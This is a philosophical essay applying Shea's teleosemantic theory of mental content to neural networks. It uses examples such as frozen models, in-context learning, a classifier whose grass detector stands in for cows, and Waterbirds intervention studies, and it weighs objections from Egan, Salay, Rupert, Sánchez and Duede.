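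We could also treat the copies as a lineage. Shea allows that cultural evolution may stabilize a habit in a group whose members learn it just by watching one another. Developers who keep copying successful models and abandon the rest might create functions in this way, and these could differ from the functions that training created. If training rewarded accuracy but the company copies whichever model keeps customers subscribed, the individual model might have the function of being accurate while the lineage has the function of retaining customers. Shea's pluralism allows both, but we would have to say which function we mean before calling an answer a failure.

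Merging networks, for example by averaging their weights, is less straightforward. Suppose one network learned to output 6 with a weight of 3 and another learned to output 10 with a weight of 5. The merged network has a weight of 4 and outputs 8, which neither network learned to do, so its history does not make 8 a success. But if both networks had learned to recognise cats and the merged one still does, feedback in both pasts helps to explain why, much as a child can inherit a trait from two parents. It therefore seems best to assess a merged network one ability at a time. Any ability that appears only after the merger has no stabilized function until further training or selection gives it one.

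On Shea's theory, a frozen network, whose weights no longer change, keeps the functions it got from training. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but nobody retrains a model that answers "Warsaw", and most people also keep writing "Warsaw" for a while. The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has.

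On Shea's account, Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person, gains content because he goes on learning. A network whose weights were drawn at random and then frozen cannot learn, so it could sort objects perfectly for years without gaining any content, apart from what it derives from its users' intentions. It could not gain content by persisting either, because it is not an organism.

### Learning within a prompt

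Frozen language models can still perform new tasks when a prompt contains examples. In the study by Merullo and colleagues, the prompt that led to the answer "Warsaw" first gave Paris as the capital of France. This example seems only to have triggered an ability the model had already learned in training, so the model's states need no new source of content.

Shea's discussion of *derived functions* is more useful for less familiar tasks. A baby prefers to look at faces and learns the patterns that distinguish them. When she begins to track a new person, her new state has the function of tracking that person if the mechanism evolved to track people by their faces, even if no feedback has stabilized the state. Conditioning is too general a mechanism to give a new association such a specific function, at least until the association affects behaviour.

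By this reasoning, what a model learns from a prompt could resemble either case. Suppose a story says that Mira lives in Leeds, and the model must later complete "Mira drove home to". If training gave the model a mechanism for tracking where a text places its characters, a state that links Mira to Leeds is like the baby's state for a new face. Its content is where the story places Mira, and the state would be wrong if it linked her to York.

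Suppose someone gives a model a prompt that labels a robin A, a trout B, an eagle A and a salmon B, and asks it to label a penguin. The model answers B. This is a mistake if the labels separate birds from fish, but correct if they separate animals that fly from animals that swim. The model's general ability to continue patterns has no function specific enough to determine which rule is correct, and the examples give the model no feedback on its answers. The person who wrote the prompt may have had birds and fish in mind, but then the standard of correctness would be derived from that person's intention.

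Feedback within a conversation might do more, because the consequence of one answer can change later answers. For example, the user might reply that B was wrong, and the model might then label an ostrich and a duck A. A model that runs code can learn from an error message in the same way. Shea's learning clause does not mention weights, so on one reading the model gains a function that lasts as long as the conversation. One objection is that the model has not learned anything, because it was always disposed to give those answers after that exact exchange. Whether this is right depends on whether the earlier exchange counts as part of the system or part of its input. It arguably belongs to the system, since the model's attention heads draw on activations from earlier tokens, and the feedback has altered these internal states. If so, even a frozen language model with randomly drawn weights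 could acquire short-lived contents, provided that it could learn from corrections.

Landau and Keren take Shea's answer to Swampman to show that a lack of evolutionary history need not prevent language models from representing. Shea has largely solved this problem, since learning can give a child or a network functions that evolution did not. For chance duplicates he has only reduced it, because a duplicate still has no content until its first effective feedback. Anyone certain that physically identical systems must have the same contents will object whether this gap lasts a minute or a million years, and it never ends for a frozen chance network that cannot learn from its prompts. Shea accepts this consequence for subpersonal states, and it seems tolerable. We could still explain everything such a network did by its weights and by what its activations correlate with, though we could not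 say that it had made a mistake.

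## The frog's fly and the cow on grass: how definite the content is

Even a complete record of a system's past can leave it unclear what its states are about. The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild, most such things are flies, and flies are food, so the cells in the frog's eye that trigger the strike correlate with small, dark, moving things, with flies and with food. Suppose the frog snaps at a rolling black bead. The cells are correct if they represent a small, dark, moving thing, even though the frog gets no meal, but wrong if they represent a fly or food. If the frog snaps at an edible beetle instead, the cells are wrong if they represent a fly but correct if they represent food. Jerry Fodor used this *indeterminacy problem* as an objection to teleosemantics in 1990.

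Fodor assumed for the sake of argument that in the frog's habitat all flies are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. Snapping at flies was then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we could describe the cells' function either way. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that selection is a causal process, which favoured hearts for pumping and not for the noise that always goes with it. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got nutritious food by detecting dark specks, and both the detecting and the eating helped them survive.

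In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga finds two sources of the problem. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns the stages of a causal chain, such as the fly, the light it reflects and the pattern on the frog's retina. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns the properties of one thing, such as being a fly, being nutritious and being small.

### Food or a dark speck

On Millikan's theory, the cells represent food, because the frog's feeding system did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, even if the frog was poor at telling food from other specks. Artiga thinks this settles which stage of the causal chain the cells represent, since a pattern of light on the retina does not feed a frog. But the system's success also depended on other conditions. An infected fly could have made the frog ill, and a nearby crow could have eaten the frog. If the content includes every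 such condition, the cells represent something like uninfected food with no crow nearby, which no biologist would say.

On Neander's theory, the cells represent a small, dark, moving thing. The frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. Infections and crows are excluded from the content for the same reason. The frog can still make visual errors. For example, a frog with damage to a brain region called the thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. But a healthy frog that snaps at a bead makes no visual error.

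Shea objects that such contents explain failure poorly. If a toad moves to a place full of small black things that are not flies, it will go hungry, yet on Neander's theory its visual states will all be correct. Neander could reply that she is explaining how the toad detects things, which depends on their visible features. Shea, who wants to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, grants that this is a different question.

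### How Shea narrows the candidates

Shea narrows the content mainly by requiring that a correlation explain success without help from a further correlation. The cells' correlation with dark specks explains how frogs got fed only if we add that dark specks tend to be nutritious flying things. Their correlation with nutritious flying things explains it directly. So on Shea's account the cells represent nutritious flying things, even though the frog cannot tell them from other dark specks. For the same reason, Shea holds that the inner state of Pietroski's kimu represents the direction free of snorf, although red things cause that state.

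Another of Shea's examples is a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. His theory implies that the frog represents water and not pitcher plants, because spawning in a pool elsewhere would succeed just as well.

Shea also relies on the idea that causal explanations favour *natural properties* over artificial combinations. Suppose a kind of frog has only ever eaten three species of fly. "Fly" is still a better candidate than "fly of species 1, 2 or 3" for explaining both what the cells correlate with and why snapping benefited the frogs, even though the narrower description fits that history perfectly.

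Another constraint is that vehicles that affect later processing differently should generally have different contents. Each cell triggers a strike at a different spot, so saying that each represents a fly at its own spot explains more than saying that they all represent a fly nearby. Similarly, frogs catch other prey by other mechanisms, which counts against assigning the content "something worth eating" to the representations in all of these mechanisms. Shea calls this a soft constraint because it follows from what makes a good explanation and has exceptions.

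These constraints do not separate "fly" from "flying nutritious object". Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between them, and calls this content "flyish". He thinks we should expect such indeterminacy in so simple a system, and that systems with more interacting parts will have more definite contents. The philosopher Karl Bergman defends a similar position by comparing indeterminate content with vagueness, and argues that accepting indeterminacy would not be catastrophic for teleosemantics.

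Artiga is less tolerant and wants a theory to give a single content wherever science and common sense expect one. He doubts that appealing to causal explanation will achieve this. For example, certain neurons in dragonflies respond to small moving targets and steer the insect towards prey. Good explanations of why these neurons evolved can mention that the prey was nutritious, small or close. Artiga directs this argument at Millikan, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises overly specific contents as a possible problem for Shea too. Shea's answer is that causal explanations leave out most details, especially the absence of things that might have gone wrong. This excludes the crow and the infection, but it works less well for the prey's being small enough to swallow, because that property helped to bring about the meal.

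### A unit that responds to grass

An image classifier can be in the frog's position. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) cites work by Beery and colleagues from 2018 for the observation that models trained on cows in pastures may fail on cows on beaches. To see what Shea's theory implies, suppose that a network learns from 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels:

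| | Cows | Camels |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 475 | 25 |
| No grass | 25 | 475 |

A hidden unit is active exactly when a photograph contains grass. Since 95% of the photographs with grass show cows, the unit's activity raises the probability of a cow from 50% to 95%. The network's task function is to label the animals correctly.

Shea has not discussed such a case, so the verdicts here apply his definitions. The unit's correlation with grass explains correct labels only if we add that cows tend to stand on grass. By the reasoning about the frog, the unit therefore represents a cow. But if the network contains the link between grass and cows, as ALCOVE contains the link between an object and its category, the unit could represent grass as a step on the way to the answer. Which is right depends on what the rest of the network does. It might be any of these:

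- The *direct network* answers "cow" if the grass unit is active and "camel" if not.
- The *voting network* also has a unit for the animal's body and one for its head, each right 90% of the time, and goes with the majority of the three.
- The *outline network* uses the grass unit to separate the animal from its background, then judges by the animal's shape alone.

The direct network is right 95% of the time. Its output only copies the state of the grass unit, so the network resembles the frog's direct route from eye to tongue. The best candidate for the unit's content is therefore "cow". On this reading, the unit misrepresents an empty pasture as containing a cow.

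In the voting network, the majority is right in 98.1% of cases if the three units make their mistakes independently. One of these units represents grass, and its connection to the output supplies the link with cows. We could instead say that all three represent "cow", with varying reliability, but as with ALCOVE, giving every step the same content would explain less about how the network works.

The grass unit would help the outline network even if cows and camels stood on grass equally often. The unit's correlation with grass explains the network's success without any link to cows, so "grass" is the clearest of the three content assignments.

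Shea's test of strengthening a correlation favours "cow" in both the direct network and the voting network. If the unit matched cows perfectly, the direct network would improve from 95% to 100% and the voting network from 98.1% to 99%. The unit already matches grass perfectly, so that correlation cannot be strengthened. The case for a different content in the voting network therefore depends on its algorithm.

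Shea needs some connections to count as steps in an algorithm and others not to, but he does not give a general rule for telling them apart. The direct network also has a learned connection from the grass unit to the output. If camels began to appear on grass and cows on sand, retraining could reverse that connection and leave the unit as it was. One could argue that this unit therefore represents grass too, with the connection as a step in the algorithm. But if any connection could count as such a step, the frog's cells could represent dark specks after all, because they have connections to its tongue.

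### Finding out which algorithm a network runs

Photographs that break the usual pattern give some evidence. On cows without grass, the direct network is always wrong. The voting network is right only when its other two units are both right, which happens 81% of the time. The outline network does as well as it does on any other cow.

Some trained networks come close to the direct network. *Cluster Paths* (2025) added a red patch to training images of cats and a blue patch to those of dogs, with a probability of 90%. The network learned to rely on the patch's colour rather than the animal's features. On Shea's theory, a state that responds to the red patch would represent a cat. This sounds odd, but it is the same kind of verdict as saying that a state triggered by dark specks represents flies.

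More often, networks seem to combine cues. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) used Waterbirds, a set of images in which researchers have placed birds on new backgrounds, so that about 95% of the waterbirds in training appear over water. After ordinary training, two types of network averaged 96.8% accuracy, but only 75.8% on the combination of bird and background where they did worst. Networks that used only the background would have got almost all of those images wrong. The background affected the answer, but evidence from the bird usually outweighed it.

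Wang and Lu then traced the influence of the background through each network. They made a second version of an image with the same bird but without the original background cue, and ran the network on both. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the background's location with those from the second run. If *z* is the original score for the network's answer, *z*₀ the score without the cue and *z*ᵣ the score after the replacement, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

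*W* = (*z* − *z*ᵣ)/(*z* − *z*₀).

For example, if the score is 8 with the original background, 3 without it and 4 after the replacement, then *W* is 4/5, or 0.8. In early layers, replacing the background's activations removed much of its effect. In more than 90% of the Waterbirds pairs, the replacement stopped working well at some layer, typically about 60% of the way through the network, and did not work well again in later layers. By then, the differences between the two runs had usually begun to spread beyond the background's location. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the background affected the score, so the 90% figure does not measure how often the background matters.

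This suggests that the early states at that location are one input to the answer, like the grass unit in the voting network, and could represent water. Later states that combine information about the bird and the background are better candidates for representing a waterbird. But each replacement changes an activation's correlations with water and with waterbirds together, so the experiment alone can't determine which of the two the activation represents.

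A more informative intervention would vary the other cues. Suppose we switch on the grass unit for photographs of camels on sand. The direct network always changes its answer to "cow". The voting network does so only when exactly one of its other units is wrong, which happens in 18% of cases. In the outline network, the change should blur the animal's outline, and a similar disturbance should also spoil the network's answers for cows.

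Knowing what each unit responds to is not enough, since the network may not use that information. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, presented at a 2026 workshop, reports that misleading visual cues could still be detected inside a model that had learned without the misleading correlation. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) tested links between hidden units and visual properties of patches in crop images. It confirmed 40.5% of the links for sugarcane, where networks depended moderately on context, but only 19.2% for cassava, where networks depended on it heavily.

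Tests for a whole algorithm can also mislead. One method searches a network's activations for directions that behave as a proposed algorithm predicts when researchers swap values between inputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method can succeed by exploiting spurious features, making a network appear to compute something it does not. This happened in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Even if a network passed such a test for the voting algorithm, we would need to check that the same states carry out the algorithm when nobody is intervening.

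### What history alone would give

The same photographs and labels could produce any of the three networks. Training only reduces error, so a network will learn any cue that helps, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that networks even prefer simple cues to more informative ones that are harder to learn. The history of the grass unit therefore includes both its response to grass and the correct answers that followed when there was a cow. Millikan and Neander choose between these in different ways, and on a natural application of their theories they would give different verdicts from Shea's:

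| Content of the grass unit | Direct network | Voting network | Outline network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Cow | Cow | Grass |
| Neander | Grass | Grass | Grass |
| Shea | Cow | Grass | Grass |

On Millikan's theory, what the unit represents depends on the part of the network that uses it. In the direct and voting networks, that part is the output layer, which does its job when there is a cow. In the outline network, it is the part that finds the animal's edges, which needs grass to be there. On Neander's theory, the unit represents grass in every network, because it responds to grass.

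Shea's verdicts best fit how these networks fail. When the direct network classifies a cow on a beach as a camel, its only source of evidence has misrepresented the animal. When the voting network makes the same mistake, the grass unit has correctly represented that there is no grass, but that fact is misleading, and another unit is also wrong. This difference affects how the networks can be repaired. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a model that relied heavily on features such as graffiti to identify objects. Removing one such feature made a model less dependent on the misleading cue, with little loss of accuracy. The same repair would fail in the direct network, which has no other evidence to use.

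But Shea's theory settles the content only once we know which algorithm the network runs, and there may be no sharp boundary between algorithms. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that networks relied mostly on the object when the background was weakly correlated with the label, and relied more on the background as the correlation rose.

Suppose the voting network's body and head units become less reliable. Once each is right less than about 81% of the time, the network does best to follow the grass unit even when both of the others disagree. It then gives every photograph the same label as the direct network, though the other units may still affect its confidence. Shea could say that the content in such cases is indeterminate between grass and cow. That is harder to accept than indeterminacy between a fly and a flying nutritious object, because for every photograph of an empty pasture,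 the network's label would be correct under one content and wrong under the other.

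## Thermostats, plants and image classifiers: when content explains behaviour

Anyone who knows a classifier's weights and a photograph's pixels can calculate how the network will classify the photograph without knowing whether its grass unit represents grass or a cow. This includes its mistakes, so the complaint that content merely labels behaviour applies to networks as much as to beehives.

### What a description of causes leaves out

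In some cases, Shea thinks we gain nothing by explaining behaviour in terms of representations. He borrows the example of a rifle from the philosopher William Ramsey. A finger pulls the trigger, the firing pin shoots forward, the cartridge ignites and a bullet leaves the barrel. On some theories, the pin's movement is both a representation that the finger has moved and an instruction to fire, but describing it this way only renames one step in the causal process. Shea calls the account without representations a *factorized* explanation, which separates how the world affects a system's inputs, how those inputs change its internal states, and how its movements affect the world.

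A factorized explanation of a rat in a maze would miss a pattern in how the rat's behaviour relates to its surroundings. The same place cells fire when the rat sees a corner from different directions, even though the light reaching its eyes varies. The rat can also reach food by various routes, using different leg movements. In what Shea calls *bridging*, many proximal inputs lead to a state that goes with one distal condition, and many movements lead to one distal outcome. If 20 patterns of light can put the rat in a certain state, and it then has 30 ways of reaching the food, the factorized explanation contains 600 separate chains of events, which a content-based explanation treats as one pattern. Shea compares the factorized view to watching a teenager's thumbs during a phone game without seeing the screen.

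This is how correct representation explains success. If the rat's state is right about where the food is, the rat will get there, whichever view of the maze produced the state and whichever route it takes. A wrong state will lead it to the wrong place by any of those routes.

### Being right and succeeding

Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* examines Godfrey-Smith and Shea's charge that purely etiological accounts give empty explanations of success. The charge compares them to the explanation in a Molière play that a drug makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means that it makes people sleep. On these accounts, the content of a honeybee's dance is the condition that explains why flights after such dances succeeded. Saying that today's flight succeeded because the dance was true then amounts to saying that it succeeded because the condition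 for success held. Shea concedes that this tells us something, since it rules out luck, but he thinks it merely places one flight under a general pattern.

Shea avoids this problem by also requiring a state to correlate with what it represents. An insect might freeze at random moments, a habit that saved its ancestors whenever a bird happened to be near. On a theory based only on the conditions for success, the state behind the freezing could represent a bird. But if birds are near 2% of the time, they are near on 2% of the occasions when the insect freezes. The state carries no information about birds, so on Shea's theory it does not represent them. If a passing shadow triggers the state instead, and a bird is near on 60% of those occasions, we can explain why the insect tends to freeze at the right time.

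Shea admits that this rarely improves predictions, because states with such functions normally correlate with what matters. He claims a larger advantage in explaining how a system performs its function. Millikan replies that true representation can explain success without any mention of natural information. Artiga argues that standard teleosemantics can answer the charge, and that if it could not, Shea's earlier theory with the added correlation would probably face the same problem.

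Artiga's second point has some force for a frog, where one state leads directly to one action and the state's content is close to the condition for success. It has less force for the robot that returns to its charger. The robot can succeed from any position on the line, so "the robot is at 2" is not a condition for success. That content explains the robot's success only together with the charger's location and the subtraction that gives the remaining distance.

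### Roots, flowers and thermostats

Bridging also gives Shea a principled way to exclude systems. He excludes the root that follows moisture because a factorized explanation of it loses nothing. A germinating seed needs to reach sunlight, which is distal, but it gets there by responding to gravity alone. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field, even when they are dead. In living bacteria, this alignment guides them towards water without oxygen. On many teleosemantic theories, the magnets represent the direction of this water. Shea disagrees, because the bacteria have only one cue.

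The flower with two cues for evening, by contrast, does qualify as representational. Its internal states may represent the time of day and direct the petals to close. Shea accepts that representation extends beyond psychology in this way. Hormones could qualify where they track facts about other animals by several routes, and so could parts of the immune system. But a cell that keeps its metabolism going under stress does not qualify on that basis, however robust the process is, because the outcome lies inside the cell.

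A system can have content that does not help to explain its behaviour. Shea imagines a thermostat with two sensors, one for heat and one for sunlight, which controls a radiator valve and an air vent. To add numbers, suppose that the target is 21 degrees, the room is at 19 and the sunlight will warm it by 2. The thermostat leaves the radiator off. We could explain this by saying that it represented that the room was about to warm up, or by saying that the valve responds to 21 − 19 − 2, which is zero. The second explanation is just as short and applies just as widely. Shea still counts the thermostat as representing, since it meets his conditions by design. A guided missile is also designed by people, but if it can reach its target in a great many ways, its behaviour may be practically impossible to explain without content.

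The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects that representation should require something more sophisticated, such as an internal model that a system can use when it is not responding to its surroundings. Shea replies that this confuses how we discover that a system has representations with what makes it have them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet the structures the theory describes also exist on Earth. The reply is convincing on this point, but it also means that showing that a network has content in Shea's sense would not show that we should use that content to explain its behaviour.

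### A classifier that only gives labels

Shea's robustness condition requires a system to produce an outcome from different inputs and in different relevant external conditions. He does not apply the condition to image classifiers, so the application here relies on his definitions.

Different photographs can count as the same input to a classifier, so counting photographs does not measure how many different inputs it can handle. Suppose a network compares each photograph with one stored picture of a cat and answers "cat" if the match is close enough. It will also accept slightly brighter copies of that picture, but these count as one input, as 19.5 and 20.5 degrees do for a temperature detector. A network that recognises a cat by its face, or by its body and tail when the face is hidden, has at least two ways of detecting that a cat is present.

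What counts as an external condition depends on how we describe the output. If the output is only the word "cat" appearing on a screen, nothing in the cat's surroundings can prevent it once the photograph is in memory. If the output is a correct label for the animal, fog, the camera's angle and a branch in front of the animal are all relevant, because each could make the label wrong. The second description fits Shea's theory better, since training stabilized correct labels. A good classifier can therefore satisfy both parts of the condition. But like the flower, it bridges mainly at its input, because it labels a cat in the same way every time and nothing it does affects the cat.

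This qualifies the case of the network that answers "cow" whenever its grass unit is active. If the network detects grass by a single cue, it resembles a flower that responds only to temperature, and on a strict reading its unit has no content. For the unit to represent a cow, the network has to meet the robustness condition in some other way. Shea similarly asks readers to add whatever details the frog case needs to meet his requirements.

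Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects that whether a classifier passes the test depends on how broad a range of conditions we consider. Classifiers often cope with incomplete or noisy images, but they can fail on kinds of noise absent from their training. Two networks of the same design might differ only in that one was trained on foggy photographs. Salay finds it implausible that the fog-trained network pursues a goal while the other merely behaves as if it did. But Shea does not require a system to have a goal in mind. He treats robustness as a matter of degree and expects it mostly in the contexts where the system's behaviour was stabilized. The network trained without foggy photographs can therefore have the task of labelling animals, even if it fails at it more often in fog.

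A network that controls a robot has more scope for bridging. Suppose it picks out ripe tomatoes and moves an arm to put them in a crate. If a tomato rolls away, the arm follows it, so many different movements end with a ripe tomato in the crate. A state that represents the tomato as 3 centimetres to the left of its true position explains why the gripper misses, whichever movement the arm makes. The model that repairs a program by editing and running its files has similar scope.

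But adding an arm does not automatically change the network's own task. If engineers attach a trained classifier to the arm, the classifier's learned task is still labelling, and filling the crate is a task the whole machine has by design. Filling the crate becomes a learned task only if training rewards getting ripe tomatoes into it.

### Parts that serve the whole

Shea would resist saying that the grass unit has its own task, such as detecting grass, just because detecting grass helped the network. For a system inside a larger one to have a task function, a stabilizing process must have operated on the smaller system itself, not just on the larger one. He suggests that the immune system might meet this requirement, because it generates many candidate responses and keeps those that work. Hormonal signalling may not, if selection and learning acted only on the whole animal. He thinks the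 brain may not either, because the selective processes within it are part of how the whole animal learns.

In ordinary gradient descent, the error is measured at the network's final output. Training changes the grass unit's weights according to their effect on that error, not according to how well the unit detects grass. So by Shea's standard, the unit has content because of the network's task.

The restriction keeps us from attributing too many contents to each unit. If every unit had its own task, the rest of the network would be part of that unit's surroundings, and we might have to say that the unit represented the state of its neighbours as well as the scene in the photograph. Some components can still have their own tasks. The reward model used in preference training is one example, because it learns from its own error before it helps to train a chatbot. A layer that engineers train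 separately to recognise edges could be another.

### Do history and correlation both contribute?

Sánchez argues that the two halves of Shea's theory do not work together. If content depends on both history and exploitable relations, each should contribute something that the other cannot. He considers people who learn to report the number of objects they see by pressing a button and the number of tones they hear by moving a slider. The brain state involved might represent the number of objects, the number of tones or number in general. Sánchez says that Shea can describe both reports as one task only by first assuming that the state represents number in general, so history does not help determine the content. He thinks the opposite happens with the frog, where selection for catching nutritious flying things already determines the content and correlation adds nothing.

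Shea could answer the first example by describing two tasks, each defined by the responses that earned a reward. Because one brain state serves both tasks, he would then have grounds for attributing a common content to it without assuming that content in advance.

A case in Shea's reply to Egan gives a better answer to the general complaint. An animal earns rewards by reaching in the direction in which an object is moving. Some of its internal states correlate with the colours of surfaces and others with motion in small areas, and a later state combines them to track the whole object's direction. Only the direction helps to explain why the animal was rewarded, but colour helps to explain how the later state comes to track direction. An explanation based on history alone would leave out colour, while one based on correlations alone would not identify direction as what the animal had to get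 right.

Sánchez mostly sets aside the algorithm, which connects the task function to the exploited relation in this case. He is right that the two overlap when only one state lies between input and behaviour, but even then the correlation requirement excludes an insect that freezes at random.

His parallel complaint, that robustness makes history unnecessary, fails because bridging explains how a system reaches an outcome but not whether reaching it is a success, as the faulty robot illustrated.

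### Content as a convenience

Egan accepts that the patterns Shea describes are real but denies that we need content to describe them. We can say that an internal state correlates with food in the corner, and that a later state correlates with reaching it. Egan regards the claim that the first state represents food as a *gloss*, a convenient summary that suits what a researcher wants to explain. She also doubts that Shea's preference for unmediated explanations is objective. A frog's cells respond both to dark specks and to food, and we find the response to food more illuminating only because we have already decided to explain how the frog gets fed.

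Shea answers with the example of a rat that sets off for food from a certain place in a maze. A place cell's firing correlates with being at that place, but also with a small black dot on the floor there and with a certain arrangement of visible features. Setting off in that direction led to food partly because the rat was at that place. The dot doesn't help explain this, though we might use it to infer where the rat was. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but only its mass tips the scales. This largely answers the charge that Shea relies on a taste for simple explanations, but it is less decisive about intermediate steps. In ALCOVE, whether a hidden node represents an object or its category depends on how we describe the algorithm, and a researcher's interests could influence that description.

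Shea distinguishes two kinds of opponent who want to avoid talk of content. Some would use only the separate ingredients, such as correlation and stabilization, and so miss the fact that these tend to occur together. Others accept the whole cluster of ingredients but will not call it representation, and Shea thinks they disagree with him only about a word. Egan denies that her objection is only about a word, because the cluster can explain success without anyone attributing content. But if the cluster includes the history that makes an outcome a success, she and Shea agree about most of the explanation. They still disagree about whether a state's content depends on what someone is trying to explain.

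Egan developed her position in a 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe the position as realist about vehicles but pragmatic about content, and call the two views "uneasy bedfellows". The combination looks workable, at least in neural networks, because we can group activation patterns by how later layers respond to them without first deciding what the patterns represent.

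Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, questions whether cognitive science aims to explain success. He thinks it explains why behaviour departs from a *null hypothesis*, the default assumption that two things are unrelated. For example, people who have briefly seen the word "stamp" without noticing it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. It would be odd to call this a success or a failure. Rupert also mentions people who believe they are dead, and people who throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. He suggests measuring how much factors such as past learning and past correlations each contribute to the variation in behaviour.

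Shea replies that Rupert is answering a wider question about everything cognitive science explains, while Shea's own question is which outcomes count as successes. He adds that the effect of "stamp" depends on properties of the vehicles, not their contents, and that delusions cause trouble partly because they misrepresent the world. Shea's reply seems right, but it limits what his theory explains. A network may behave in ways that its task does not explain, such as confusing two labels because their activation patterns overlap. Rupert's statistics would suit those cases better, although they would not show which labels were wrong.

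### Does content cause anything?

Salay's main objection is that Shea confuses what triggers an event (its *efficient cause*, in Aristotle's terms) with what the event is for (its *final cause*). Changes in temperature and light make a bear eat heavily in autumn. The coming hibernation does not make it eat, though hibernation helps explain why bears have the habit. Likewise, pixels and arithmetic produce a classifier's answer "dog", and the concept of a dog plays no part in the calculation. She adds that a system's parts do not cause its actions. Moving feet, for example, are part of walking, not a separate event that causes it.

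Shea claims only that contents explain behaviour, and leaves open whether they also cause it. He borrows a distinction from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who point out that a square peg will not fit a round hole of the same area. Particular bits of wood stop the peg, but its squareness explains why it would have stuck whichever bits had touched. Similarly, a true representation explains why a rat reached food, whichever chain of nerve signals took it there. In the classifier's case, content also refers to real causes in the past. A state's correlation with dogs helped to reduce errors during training, which is partly why the weights have their current values.

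Salay is more convincing when she says that factorized explanations are weak competitors. *Dynamical systems theory*, which describes how a system's overall state changes over time, can also ignore the details of individual limb movements. It might describe a rat as tending towards the food from anywhere in the maze. Bridging alone therefore does not show that we need representation. The case for content is stronger when content also explains particular mistakes, such as a rat taking the long way round because of a stray connection between two place cells.

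Salay proposes to explain how agents come to recognise abstract patterns and use representations outside themselves, instead of looking for content inside the head. This approach may well be right for language and deliberate reasoning, which Shea's theory does not cover. But it does not rule out his account of simpler internal states.

### Whether trained models represent their targets

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) asks instead whether neural networks represent their targets as scientific models can, by resembling them, as a scale model resembles a bridge. He accepts that they do, because their inputs and outputs stand for measurable features. But he classes them as highly idealized models, and sees no good reason to think that their inner units and weights match parts of the target. He compares them to a model that simulates fluid flow on a flat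 grid, which reproduces large-scale patterns without matching what fluids are made of.

Shea's theory concerns the other sense of representation, in which a state represents by helping a system to do something. Duede thinks it is trivial that networks represent in this sense. Shea's conditions make the claim less trivial, but they do not require the parts of a network to correspond to the parts of what it represents. For example, a network can represent that a photograph contains a cat without having units that correspond to the cat's organs.

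Some of Duede's doubts apply to both senses. He discusses a study of a network that predicts a property of materials. The researchers interpreted its early layers as grouping chemical elements and its later layers as representing how the elements interact. Duede objects that these patterns do not show that the network has combined simple concepts into more complex ones. A map of which pixels matter most to the answer "eagle" may also leave it unclear whether the network relies on the beak or on the blurred background common in wildlife photographs. Shea would agree that correlations like these do not establish content.

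Later interventions have weakened the general scepticism Duede expressed in early 2023. Changing the encoded disc in an Othello network, or the encoded line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, altered the prediction in the expected way. Duede also argues that if every unit contributes to representing everything, a single unit need not mean anything. That is a problem for interpreting units one at a time, but Shea usually treats patterns across many units as the vehicles of content.

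Duede also cites *adversarial examples*, images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give a wrong label with high confidence. On Shea's theory, the network's states can still have content when this happens, since a state can wrongly represent something as a cat. But if the altered pixels change the label while leaving the animal's shape intact, the network may have been relying on something other than shape. Researchers would then have to reconsider what its earlier states represented, even in photographs it labelled correctly.
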